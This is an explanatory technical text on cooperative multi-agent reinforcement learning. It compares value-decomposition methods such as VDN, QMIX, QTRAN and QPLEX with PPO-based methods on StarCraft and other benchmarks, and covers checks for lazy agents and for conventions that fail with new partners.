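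For StarCraft, Rashid and colleagues used agent networks with 64 recurrent units and a mixing network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The buffer held the latest 5,000 episodes. After every episode, the algorithm took one gradient step on a batch of 32 whole episodes, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and $\gamma = 0.99$. It refreshed the target networks every 200 episodes. The exploration rate $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps.

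### A game in which the sum costs a point

Rashid and colleagues built a small game to show what VDN loses by adding the agents' individual values together. In the first step, only agent 1's choice matters. If it plays A, the team gets 7 whatever it does next. If it plays B, the reward depends on what both agents do next: 8 if both play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if both play A. The best plan is to play B throughout and earn 8.

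No sum of the agents' individual values can match the rewards in the second state. Switching one agent from A to B adds 1 to the reward, so in a sum, switching the other would also have to add 1, but it adds 7. A monotonic function can match these rewards. If each agent values A at 0 and B at 1, the function maps totals of 0, 1 and 2 to rewards of 0, 1 and 8, which never fall as the total rises.

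Both methods trained for 5,000 episodes with entirely random actions, so that neither could fail through lack of exploration. They learned these values for the second state:

| Actions | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN's values are close to the best fit a sum can achieve, which is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN would still choose correctly in this state, since B, B has the highest value. But because it values the state at only about 6.5, it chooses wrongly one step earlier, where it values A at 6.94 and B at 6.35, picks A, and earns 7. QMIX values A at 6.93 and B at 7.92, the discounted payoffs of 7 and 8, so it picks B and earns 8.

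Independent Q-learners also earn 7 in this game, because with a partner that acts at random, action B in the second state is worth only $(1 + 8)/2 = 4.5$ to each of them. A version of QMIX with a single linear mixing layer earns 7 too, so QMIX's advantage here comes from the nonlinear mixing.

### What QMIX achieved in StarCraft

The journal paper also introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The team earns rewards for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning the battle.

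The table gives Rashid and colleagues' median win rates, in percent, for seven of the battles. The last column shows the results for a simple rule in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the full results.

| Battle | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
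| 10 marines against 11 | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings on each side | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Mixed squad of 10 against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average of all 14** | 31 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

COMA, an actor-critic method with one central critic, averaged 17.5%, less than the simple rule. QMIX did best overall, but most of its lead over VDN came from three battles, those with the colossi, the 27 marines and the mixed squad. These account for 154 of the 166 percentage points in its lead summed over all 14 battles. Independent Q-learning did best in the battle with banelings.

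These results are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers have re-evaluated the methods and built a successor benchmark, SMACv2. But the paper's follow-up experiments remain useful because they show that QMIX didn't outperform other methods for the reason its designers expected. Plots of the trained mixing networks showed almost linear functions at nearly every step. The designers then trained a version with two linear layers and nothing nonlinear between them, which can only compute a weighted sum, and it recovered most of QMIX's performance. A version with a single linear layer did worse on the harder battles, even though it can represent exactly the same functions.

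Access to the global state and the extra layer both mattered more than nonlinearity. Adding a state-dependent term improved VDN, though not to QMIX's level, and the extra layer seems to make the weights easier to learn. The two-step game shows that QMIX can represent value functions that VDN can't, so it doesn't explain most of QMIX's success in StarCraft.

### A matrix that no monotonic function fits

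Monotonicity fails when an agent's preferred action depends on what its partner does in the same step. The standard example is a one-step game from Son and colleagues, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the reward:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 3** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

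The agent should play action 1 if its partner plays 1, but avoid it if its partner plays 2. No monotonic function can fit this table. If the agent valued action 1 at least as highly as action 2, then $Q_{tot}$ with a partner on 2 would have to be at least as high for action 1 as for action 2, but action 1 earns −12 there and action 2 earns 0. If the agent valued action 2 more highly, then $Q_{tot}$ with a partner on 1 would have to be at least as high for action 2 as for action 1, but action 2 earns −12 there and action 1 earns 8.

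Agents that learn from averages also do badly in this game. Against a partner that picks its actions uniformly at random, action 1 earns $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 = -5.33$ on average, while actions 2 and 3 each earn $(-12 + 0 + 0)/3 = -4$. Each agent therefore learns to prefer the safer actions 2 and 3, and the pair earns 0 instead of 8. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation, and it also kept MADDPG away from the narrow path in its test game.

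Less exploration makes the trap worse. If the partner plays action 1 with probability $p$, action 1 earns $20p - 12$ on average and a safe action earns $-12p$, so action 1 is better only when $p$ is above 37.5%. Once both agents prefer a safe action and explore at random 10% of the time, $p$ is about 3.3%. Action 1 then earns about −11.3, and both agents try it together about once in 900 rounds.

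*QPLEX* (2020) lists the values that several trained methods gave to the best joint action in this game. The true value is 8, but VDN's estimate was −6.2 and QMIX's was −8.0.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, blame the loss, which under uniform exploration counts all nine joint actions equally. They argue that even a perfect optimiser would sacrifice the single good outcome to fit the other eight, and they give −12 as the resulting value of the best joint action. But for this matrix the arithmetic contradicts them:

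| Monotonic fit | Both play 1 (true value 8) | One plays 1 (−12) | Neither plays 1 (0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given in *Weighted QMIX* | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
| Matches what QMIX learned | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
| Best fit with the right choice | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

The fit in the last row has the smallest error, and it leads both agents to play 1. QMIX can represent this fit, but training didn't reach it, probably because the row averages push both agents towards the safe actions early on and gradient descent then settles on the best fit that keeps those preferences. The argument about the loss does hold for harsher penalties. With −20 in place of −12, the safe fit has an error of 627 and the best fit that leads to the right choice has an error of 800, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the safe fit.

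QMIX can still choose correctly in some non-monotonic games. Suppose the team earns 2 if both agents play A, 1 if only one plays B, and 8 if both play B. Each agent's preference again depends on what its partner does. QMIX's best fit averages the three low rewards (2, 1 and 1) to 1.33 and keeps the 8, so both agents correctly choose B.

QMIX is also limited by what each agent can observe. Suppose attacking is right when a hidden enemy is weak and wrong when it is strong. An agent that can't tell the two situations apart has to rank its actions the same way in both. The mixing network's input does distinguish them, but the network can't reverse the agent's ranking.

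### Repairs and what they cost

The agents in the penalty game would earn 8 if each valued action 1 above the others. They can therefore keep their way of acting, but they need a training method that leads them to those values.

**QTRAN** separates the estimate of the team's return from the values the agents act on. One network learns the joint value $Q$ with no restriction on its form. The agents' values add up as in VDN, but their sum doesn't have to equal $Q$ everywhere. With a correction term $V$ that doesn't depend on the actions, it only has to satisfy

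$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if every agent plays its own best action} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the penalty game, let each agent value action 1 at 4 and the others at 0, with $V = 0$. The sum is 8 when both agents play action 1 and 0 when neither does, which matches the true value in both cases. When only one plays it, the sum is 4, well above the true value of −12. Because the sum is never below the true value and equals it at the joint action the agents choose, no other joint action can be better.

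In practice, QTRAN enforces these conditions only through penalties in the loss, so they hold approximately at best. It learned the penalty matrix correctly, and Son and colleagues report that its advantage over VDN and QMIX grew as penalties for failed cooperation became harsher. It did much worse in StarCraft, where Rashid and colleagues tried it on three SMAC battles, found that it barely beat independent Q-learning on relatively easy ones, and left it out of the full comparison. Son and colleagues also claim that QTRAN can handle any task in which suitable individual values exist. Amato points out that their proof shows only that QTRAN's solutions satisfy IGM, not that QTRAN can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

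**Weighted QMIX** keeps the monotonic mix but weights errors differently across joint actions. In its ideal form, the best joint action has weight 1 in the loss and all the others have a small weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss of the correct fit to the penalty matrix drops from 288 to 28.8. The fit that QMIX learned still has a loss of 262.4, because its largest error is on the best joint action, which keeps its full weight.

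Rashid and colleagues prove that for a small enough $\alpha$ this always recovers the best joint action, provided that the values are stored exactly in a table and every agent sees the full state. But the best joint action isn't known in advance, so the practical versions use approximations. The optimistic version gives full weight to any joint action whose value $Q_{tot}$ currently underestimates, since that action might turn out to be the best. To detect underestimates, it trains a second, unrestricted network to estimate the team's return, which adds computation and can itself learn badly.

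They tested the method on a predator-prey task in which eight agents hunt together and the team loses 2 points whenever one agent attempts a capture alone. QMIX and MADDPG never achieved a positive score. QTRAN solved the task, and both versions of Weighted QMIX solved it faster. Weighted QMIX also did much better than QMIX in two of the easier StarCraft battles when exploration was spread over a million steps instead of 50,000. But in the battle of 6 zealots against 24 zerglings, QMIX with the longer exploration was the only method to win at all. Weighted QMIX improved a good deal there after they changed the second network, so that network was at least part of the problem.

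**QPLEX** builds IGM into the network without requiring monotonicity. It splits each agent's values into the value of its best action, $V_i = \max_{a_i} Q_i$, and the *advantage* of each action, $A_i = Q_i - V_i$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. In simplified form, the combined value is

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \left[V_i + \lambda_i(s, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(a_i)\right], \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

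When every agent plays its own best action, all the advantages are 0. Any other choice lowers the combined value, so IGM always holds. The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action, which lets QPLEX fit the penalty matrix exactly. For example, both agents can have $V_i = 4$ and an advantage of −1 for actions 2 and 3. If only one agent leaves action 1, its weight is 20 and the combined value is $8 - 20 = -12$. If both leave, each weight is 4 and the combined value is $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$.

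QPLEX did learn this matrix almost perfectly. With the agents' full histories as input, it can represent every function that satisfies IGM. Amato notes that common implementations feed the weights only the state, so they lose that guarantee when agents see only part of the state. He still counts QPLEX among the best-performing methods of its kind. But a method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. In the predator-prey task of Rashid and colleagues, QPLEX failed just as QMIX did.

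**MAVEN**, which Mahajan and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes how the agents explore instead. At the start of each episode, a higher-level policy sets a shared variable that all the agents' action values depend on for the whole episode. An extra term in the loss rewards the team for behaving differently under different values of this variable. In the penalty game, one value could come to stand for "both play 1", and the pair would then get the reward of 8 regularly instead of once in 900 rounds. According to Rashid and colleagues, MAVEN brought large gains in some SMAC battles. But the agents need access to the initial state and must communicate at the first step of every episode, so they are no longer fully independent after training.

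### Removing the constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) drops monotonicity altogether and lets the mixing weights take either sign, so that the network can fit any matrix. But the agents' own best actions may then not match the team's. In the penalty game, each agent could value action 1 at 0 and the safe actions at 1, and the mixing network could turn two zeros into 8, a zero and a one into −12, and two ones into 0. All nine predictions would be correct, but both agents would still choose safe actions.

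Hu and colleagues found that under uniform exploration, QMIX without the monotonicity constraint misses the best joint action, just as ordinary QMIX does. But when exploration mostly followed the agents' current preferences, the unconstrained version consistently found the best joint action in a difficult matrix game. They also report that it outperformed monotonic methods on larger benchmarks.

Their explanation is that near-greedy exploration makes the bad solutions unstable, so learning drifts away from them. They offer a proof for one-step games, but the central theorem can't be right as stated. According to the theorem, the loss curves downwards in some direction at a bad solution with zero loss. But the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it can never be less than zero, and a function can't curve downwards from its lowest possible value. In the example above, every prediction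 is already correct, so there is no error to learn from, however the agents explore. The experiments may still be sound. Training might tend to reach good solutions before bad ones, but showing that would need a different proof.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies QMIX outside games and robotics, to teams of language-model agents. Its hypernetworks and non-negative mixing weights are much like those in the original.

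## Choosing between these methods and simpler ones

MADDPG and QMIX are no longer the obvious places to start, because several comparisons between 2020 and 2022 found that simpler methods built on PPO, a single-agent algorithm, often did as well or better. Which method suits a task depends mainly on the task's rewards, its actions and what the agents can see.

### Multi-agent PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that discourages large changes to the policy. It collects a batch of fresh experience, trains on it a few times and discards it, so it has no replay buffer that could go stale. For each action in the batch, PPO estimates the advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. It also computes the ratio $\rho$ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data. The actor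 then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the clipping range, not the exploration rate. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action that had probability 0.5 turned out well. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that. If the action turned out badly, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4 and is flat below that.

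Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that takes only that agent's observations as input. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses the same actors but also gives the critic global information. MAPPO's critic estimates the value of the state and, unlike MADDPG's, doesn't take the agents' actions as input.

PPO's clipping probably makes non-stationarity less harmful, since an agent's environment is steadier when its partners change slowly. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues removed the clipping from independent PPO, and it did poorly in all six battles they tried. Lowering the learning rate instead didn't give the same benefit. But clipping limits each agent's policy changes separately, so if ten agents each make an action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as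 likely.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) recommend tuning MAPPO with a clipping range below 0.2, large batches, and at most 10 passes over each batch in difficult tasks. Single-agent users of PPO often split a batch into 32 or 64 parts, but leaving it whole worked best in 22 of 23 StarCraft battles. Rescaling the critic's targets to a standard range never hurt performance and often improved it a lot.

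### Five questions about the task

The choice of method depends first on the rewards. QMIX trains on a single team reward, so it doesn't suit agents with different owners or goals. MADDPG and independent learning can both handle separate rewards, but independent learning is more realistic for rival firms.

The choice also depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. QMIX requires discrete actions, while MADDPG was built for continuous ones. PPO can handle either, because its actor can output a probability for each discrete action or the mean and spread of a continuous one.

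The third question is whether a simulator can supply every agent's information during training. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that without a central training phase, agents have to learn separately while they interact. The simulator's speed also matters, because MADDPG and QMIX can reuse old experience many times, while PPO needs a steady supply of new experience.

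Training takes more computation as the number of agents grows, especially with MADDPG, which has a separate critic for each agent. Agents of the same type can reduce this computation by sharing one set of network weights, trained on all their experience. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) found in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* that sharing raised average returns in every environment they tested except simple matrix games, most clearly where rewards were rare.

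If the agents will meet new partners after training, the designer has to vary their partners during training, because none of these methods prepares agents for new partners by default. The designer also has to decide whether to give the critic information about teammates that the training algorithm doesn't control. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studies this choice and notes that earlier algorithms for such mixed teams used only the controlled agents' information.

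| | Independent learning | MADDPG | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewards** | Shared or separate | Shared or separate | Shared | Shared in the main tests |
| **Actions** | Either, with PPO | Continuous, or discrete with a workaround | Discrete | Either, but mostly discrete in tests |
| **Information for training** | Each agent's own | All observations and actions | All histories and actions, plus the global state | Global information for the critic |
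| **Cost of another agent** | Low if agents share weights | Another critic, and larger critics | Another input to the mixing network | Often a larger critic input |
| **New partners** | Need varied training | Ensembles help unevenly | Need varied training | Need varied training |

For a team with a shared reward and a fast simulator, independent PPO is a sensible first attempt. If it fails because agents can't observe something important, a reasonable next step is MAPPO, which adds global information to the critic. QMIX is worth trying when actions are discrete, rewards are frequent and experience is hard to collect. MADDPG is a reasonable option for continuous actions, especially when agents have conflicting interests and a simulator can provide the critics with all agents' observations and actions.

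### The comparisons behind this advice

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran independent PPO on 16 battles from SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark that made QMIX well known. Independent PPO clearly beat QMIX in three difficult battles. With 6 zealots against 24 zerglings, it had a median win rate of 80%, while an early version of MAPPO from another team had 0%. With 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots, the rates were 60% and about 9%. Results also became much worse in several hard battles when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own critics the full state.

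Yu and colleagues then got much better results from MAPPO. The table shows some of their median win rates, in percent, and averages calculated from their full results.

| Battle | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 70 | 39 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88 | 84 | 9 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
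| **Average of all 23** | 97 | 95 | 87 |

The critic's input probably explains part of the improvement over the early MAPPO. Yu and colleagues found that joining all the agents' observations made the input too large in battles with many units. The simulator's summary of the state was smaller, but it left out details such as which actions an agent could take. Combining the summary with the agent's own observation worked better, and removing duplicated information helped further in a few battles.

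More than half of MAPPO's total lead over QMIX comes from two battles, those with the 27 marines and the hydralisks, but QMIX can do well in both. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) changed QMIX's optimiser, lengthened exploration, enlarged the networks and calculated training targets over several steps. With settings tuned for each battle, QMIX's best median win rate rose from 56% to 100% with the marines and from 0% to 93% with the hydralisks. Yu and colleagues had also tuned QMIX, with as large a search as they used for MAPPO, so even careful researchers can miss settings that greatly affect the results.

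Tuning also shrinks the differences between QMIX and its relatives. When Hu and colleagues tuned them all the same way, QMIX averaged 94.9% over nine hard battles and a predator-prey task, compared with 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 90.5% for Weighted QMIX. VDN had won no battles with the 27 marines in the tests by QMIX's designers, but here its median win rate was 100%. So the large gap in those earlier tests came more from the training setup than from the limits of VDN's method of adding the agents' values.

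PPO's advantage over QMIX is clearer in Google Research Football, where a small team tries to score against scripted opponents. Across six scenarios, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts, while QMIX never exceeded 16%. Each agent already observes the whole state, so MAPPO is identical to independent PPO here, and a central critic can't explain the difference.

Papoudakis and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine methods on 25 cooperative tasks with five training runs each. No method was best on every task. In a simulated warehouse where four robots earn a reward only for completed deliveries, MAPPO's return was 49.4 and independent PPO's was 31.8, but QMIX's and MADDPG's were both below 1. In a predator-prey task with frequent rewards, QMIX had the highest return at 31.2, compared with 18.5 for MAPPO and 12.5 for MADDPG.

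These results favour PPO more than they would if experience were expensive. Papoudakis and colleagues gave methods without a replay buffer ten times as much experience, 40 million steps against 4 million in the warehouse, because simulated steps are cheap. Someone training on real robots should discount PPO's lead there. (Yu and colleagues gave QMIX and MAPPO equal amounts of experience in football, so this objection doesn't apply to those results.)

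MADDPG did worse than every method except COMA in most of the 25 tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its very low returns in the grid worlds to the Gumbel-Softmax workaround. All the tasks had discrete actions and a shared reward, so the results provide little evidence of how MADDPG performs in the settings that suit it best.

Changing the method didn't solve relative overgeneralisation. In a repeated matrix game, the best joint actions earned 250 per episode and the safe one earned 50. Once the penalty for a failed attempt at the best actions reached 25, all nine methods earned only about 50.

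Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a different problem with the StarCraft results. They trained agents that observed only their own identity number and the current time step, with no information about allies or enemies. In some battles, including the one with 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side, MAPPO agents trained this way did as well as those with normal observations. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX learned a good policy this way in all but four battles, which included the battles with the hydralisks and the 24 zerglings.

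Each battle in a SMAC scenario starts with the same units in the same places, so a team can largely memorise a sequence of moves. SMACv2 varies the units and their starting positions. In an optional mode, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so the other agents may need information that only that agent has. Ellis and colleagues report that leading methods struggled in many of the new scenarios. High scores in the original SMAC are therefore weak evidence that a method can coordinate agents that see different things.

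All these comparisons are several years old. They are more useful for seeing which features of a task matter than for ranking today's methods.

### When a central critic is worth having

On average, fully trained central and local critics give the actors the same gradient, as the section on MADDPG explained. Even perfect knowledge of every joint action therefore doesn't help the actors escape a bad compromise. Lyu and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents earn 11 if both choose action 1. If only one does, they get −30 or 0, depending on the other's choice. Against a partner that picks among three actions at random, the averages for actions 1 and 3 are

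$$\frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} \approx -6.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 + 6 + 5}{3} \approx 3.7$$

A central critic quickly learns that the best outcome is worth 11. But each actor's update still averages over what its partner does, so both agents move towards action 3 and end up with 5. A single controller that chose both actions would find the outcome worth 11.

The extra noise from a central critic can also grow with the size of the task. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment. As the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12, the central critic fell behind the local one.

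But in practice critics are never fully trained, and global information should help them most when agents can't see something that strongly affects their reward. The warehouse results fit this explanation. Each robot sees only a 3×3 area. With two robots, MAPPO scored 21.2 and independent PPO 20.2. With four robots, which can block each other in narrow passages, MAPPO scored 49.4 and independent PPO 31.8.

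The pattern is similar in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues let MAPPO's critic see the player's own cards too. With two players, MAPPO and independent PPO both averaged about 24 points out of 25. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and independent PPO 20.8.

A critic that sees only the true state can also mislead the actors, as in the tiger game. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes pitfalls of giving a critic information that the policy lacks, and its guarantees require extra conditions or modified algorithms. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends local critics by default if central training is impractical.

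Independent PPO and MAPPO differ only in the critic's input, so both are easy to test on the actual task. Each should get the same amount of experience and tuning, and several training runs, because results can vary widely between runs. In the battle with the 27 marines, for example, independent PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

### Current uses of centralised training

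Transport researchers apply multi-agent learning to traffic lights, connected vehicles, logistics and ride services. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) lists centralised training with decentralised execution as one of the three main designs. Simulators such as SUMO and CARLA make central training possible, but differences between simulation and real roads still hold back deployment.

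Robotics researchers use the approach too. *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) describes a team of four-legged robots that learns to pull a load by cables. In a test with two robots, a critic with global information predicted returns more accurately than one without it, and robots trained with it earned higher rewards.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models, including the teams in *Agent Q-Mix*. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses a central critic to train a single model on mathematics problems. The critic receives the reference answer, which is hidden from the model. Training rewards rose faster with this help, but the model's score on a separate set of competition problems also peaked earlier, a sign that it had begun to overfit its small training set.

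## Checking a trained team for coordination failures

A team can earn a high training score even if one agent does almost nothing, or if its agents rely on habits that agents outside the team don't share. The training score doesn't reveal these problems because it always comes from the same agents on the same task. To find them, an engineer has to change one agent's actions, its partner, or the size of the task after training.

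### Agents that stop contributing

When a team shares one reward, no agent observes how much of it came from its own actions. This is the *credit assignment* problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) links it to agents that grow complacent over time, and notes that learners also struggle to tell a teammate's exploration from chance events. Researchers call an agent that contributes little a *lazy agent*.

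An agent can become lazy because its teammate is more skilled. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one player is the better scorer, a shot by the other usually wastes a chance, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting, gets no practice and never catches up.

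Noise can have the same effect. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, share a reward of 10 when A delivers a parcel, plus 2 when B sorts the next one. A delivers half the time and B sorts a quarter of the time, so the average reward is 5.5. If A delivers while B idles, the team gets 10. A method that compares this with the average gives both robots a signal of +4.5, and B becomes more likely to idle.

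Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed COMA to remove this noise. Its central critic estimates the value of joint actions, and the training signal for agent $i$ is

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i|h_i)\, Q(s, (a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}))$$

The sum, called the *counterfactual baseline*, averages over the actions agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by its own policy, with the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ held fixed. If A delivers, B's baseline is $0.25 \times 12 + 0.75 \times 10 = 10.5$, so B's signal for idling is $10 - 10.5 = -0.5$.

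| What happened | Reward | Ordinary signal for B | COMA's signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers, B idles | 10 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| A fails, B idles | 0 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| A delivers, B sorts | 12 | +6.5 | +1.5 |
| A fails, B sorts | 2 | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Both signals have the same averages, −0.5 for idling and +1.5 for sorting. Foerster and colleagues prove that this holds generally, because the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. COMA therefore helps when a noisy signal has made an agent lazy. It wouldn't help the weaker football player, because the team does score fewer goals at that stage when that player shoots.

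In four small StarCraft battles, COMA's average win rate ranged from 47% to 87%, which was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the same method with an ordinary baseline. In the battle where COMA won 47% of games, a hand-written rule won 63%. COMA also did worse than a simple rule in the later SMAC battles, so the results support the counterfactual idea more than they support COMA as a whole.

The same idea gives a direct test for laziness. *Difference rewards*, an older technique that inspired COMA, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action $c_i$, such as standing still:

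$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r(s, (c_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}))$$

Computing this at every training step requires a simulator that can replay the same situation with a different action. After training, it is enough to run whole episodes with one agent on its default action and compare the average returns. If a team's average return is normally 40, but falls to 12 when agent 1 takes its default action and only to 39 when agent 2 does, agent 2 is probably lazy.

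If the default action is to stand still, a robot may block a corridor, which makes the trained robot look useful merely for moving out of the way. It helps to try a second default, such as random movement. Two agents that can each do the whole job will both look lazy when tested one at a time, so it helps to disable them together as well. An agent may also contribute little because the task has nothing more for it to do. To check this, the engineer can freeze its teammates' policies and retrain that agent alone. If the team's return rises, the agent could have contributed more.

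One remedy is to let the agents share network weights. Sunehag and colleagues tested this in a game where two players carry objects back through a single corridor. Their method, VDN, produced a lazy agent when each player had its own network. With shared weights and an input that identified each player, the team learned the task perfectly. In another game, an apple earned the team 10 points if one player ate it and 1 if the other did. Sharing weights caused trouble there because a single network had to fit values of very different sizes.

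In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) instead estimate whether each agent's observations are causally related to the team reward. They penalise agents for which they find no such relation, and report that this improved both the team's results and the agents' individual abilities. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports the same problem in teams of language models. Some recent methods resample one agent's message, or suppress the other agents' attention to it, and measure how much later decisions change. This is similar to the default-action test, but applied to a message instead of an action.

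### Conventions that strangers don't share

A *convention* is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only with partners who share it. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, the card game in which players can't see their own cards. One player can hint "blue" to make the other play the leftmost card. This works for two agents that trained together, but an unfamiliar partner will take the hint as information about blue cards.

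Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0 and earn that reward every time. Another pair will probably settle on a different one. If agents from separate pairs then meet, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but ordinary training leads agents away from it because a pair can earn more on any of the others.

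Other-Play changes the training so that arbitrary choices stop paying off. In every episode, it relabels each agent's observations and actions at random, using only relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now matches a copy of itself only one time in nine. The odd lever has a different payoff, so it keeps its label, and both agents learn to pull it. Formally, Other-Play looks for

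$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $J$ is the pair's return.

Relabelling helps only if the game contains an option that stands out, like the odd lever. In the corridor with two equally good lanes, every policy earns an average of 0 with a randomly relabelled partner. To do better, the robots would need an outside rule, such as "keep to the north lane when heading east".

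Hu and colleagues tested agents in Hanabi, where the best possible score is 25. Their base method was SAD, a strong algorithm for agents that train together. They tried shuffling the colours of the cards and adding a task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds, and then paired agents from different runs in a *rematching test*, which they call cross-play.

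| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD and both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The training scores are almost identical, but the scores with new partners differ by nearly 20 points. The prediction task, designed specifically for Hanabi, helped more than Other-Play did. It probably encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on private signals.

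Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with Other-Play and the prediction task, and 9.15 with a leading agent trained by ordinary self-play. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck, tied in 2 and did worse in 3.

The self-play agent in this trial had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed. Rematching agents from near-identical training runs can therefore be too easy a test, and it is better to vary the network design or the training method as well. Even then, agents may share habits that people don't have.

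Another test takes less compute because it needs only one training run. The engineer pairs an agent with a relabelled copy of itself, as Other-Play does during training. If the score falls, the agent relies on arbitrary labels. But this test can miss conventions that survive the relabelling. For example, one of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, which still works when the colours are shuffled.

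Other-Play also requires someone to supply the relabellings. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them automatically is computationally hard. They instead use k-level reasoning, in which each level of agents learns to respond to the level below, starting from a very simple policy. Hu and colleagues had tried this in Hanabi without success, and noted that it must fail in the lever game. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels together and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including one that imitates human play. So a method that fails in the lever game may still work in richer games, where agents have more information than the labels.

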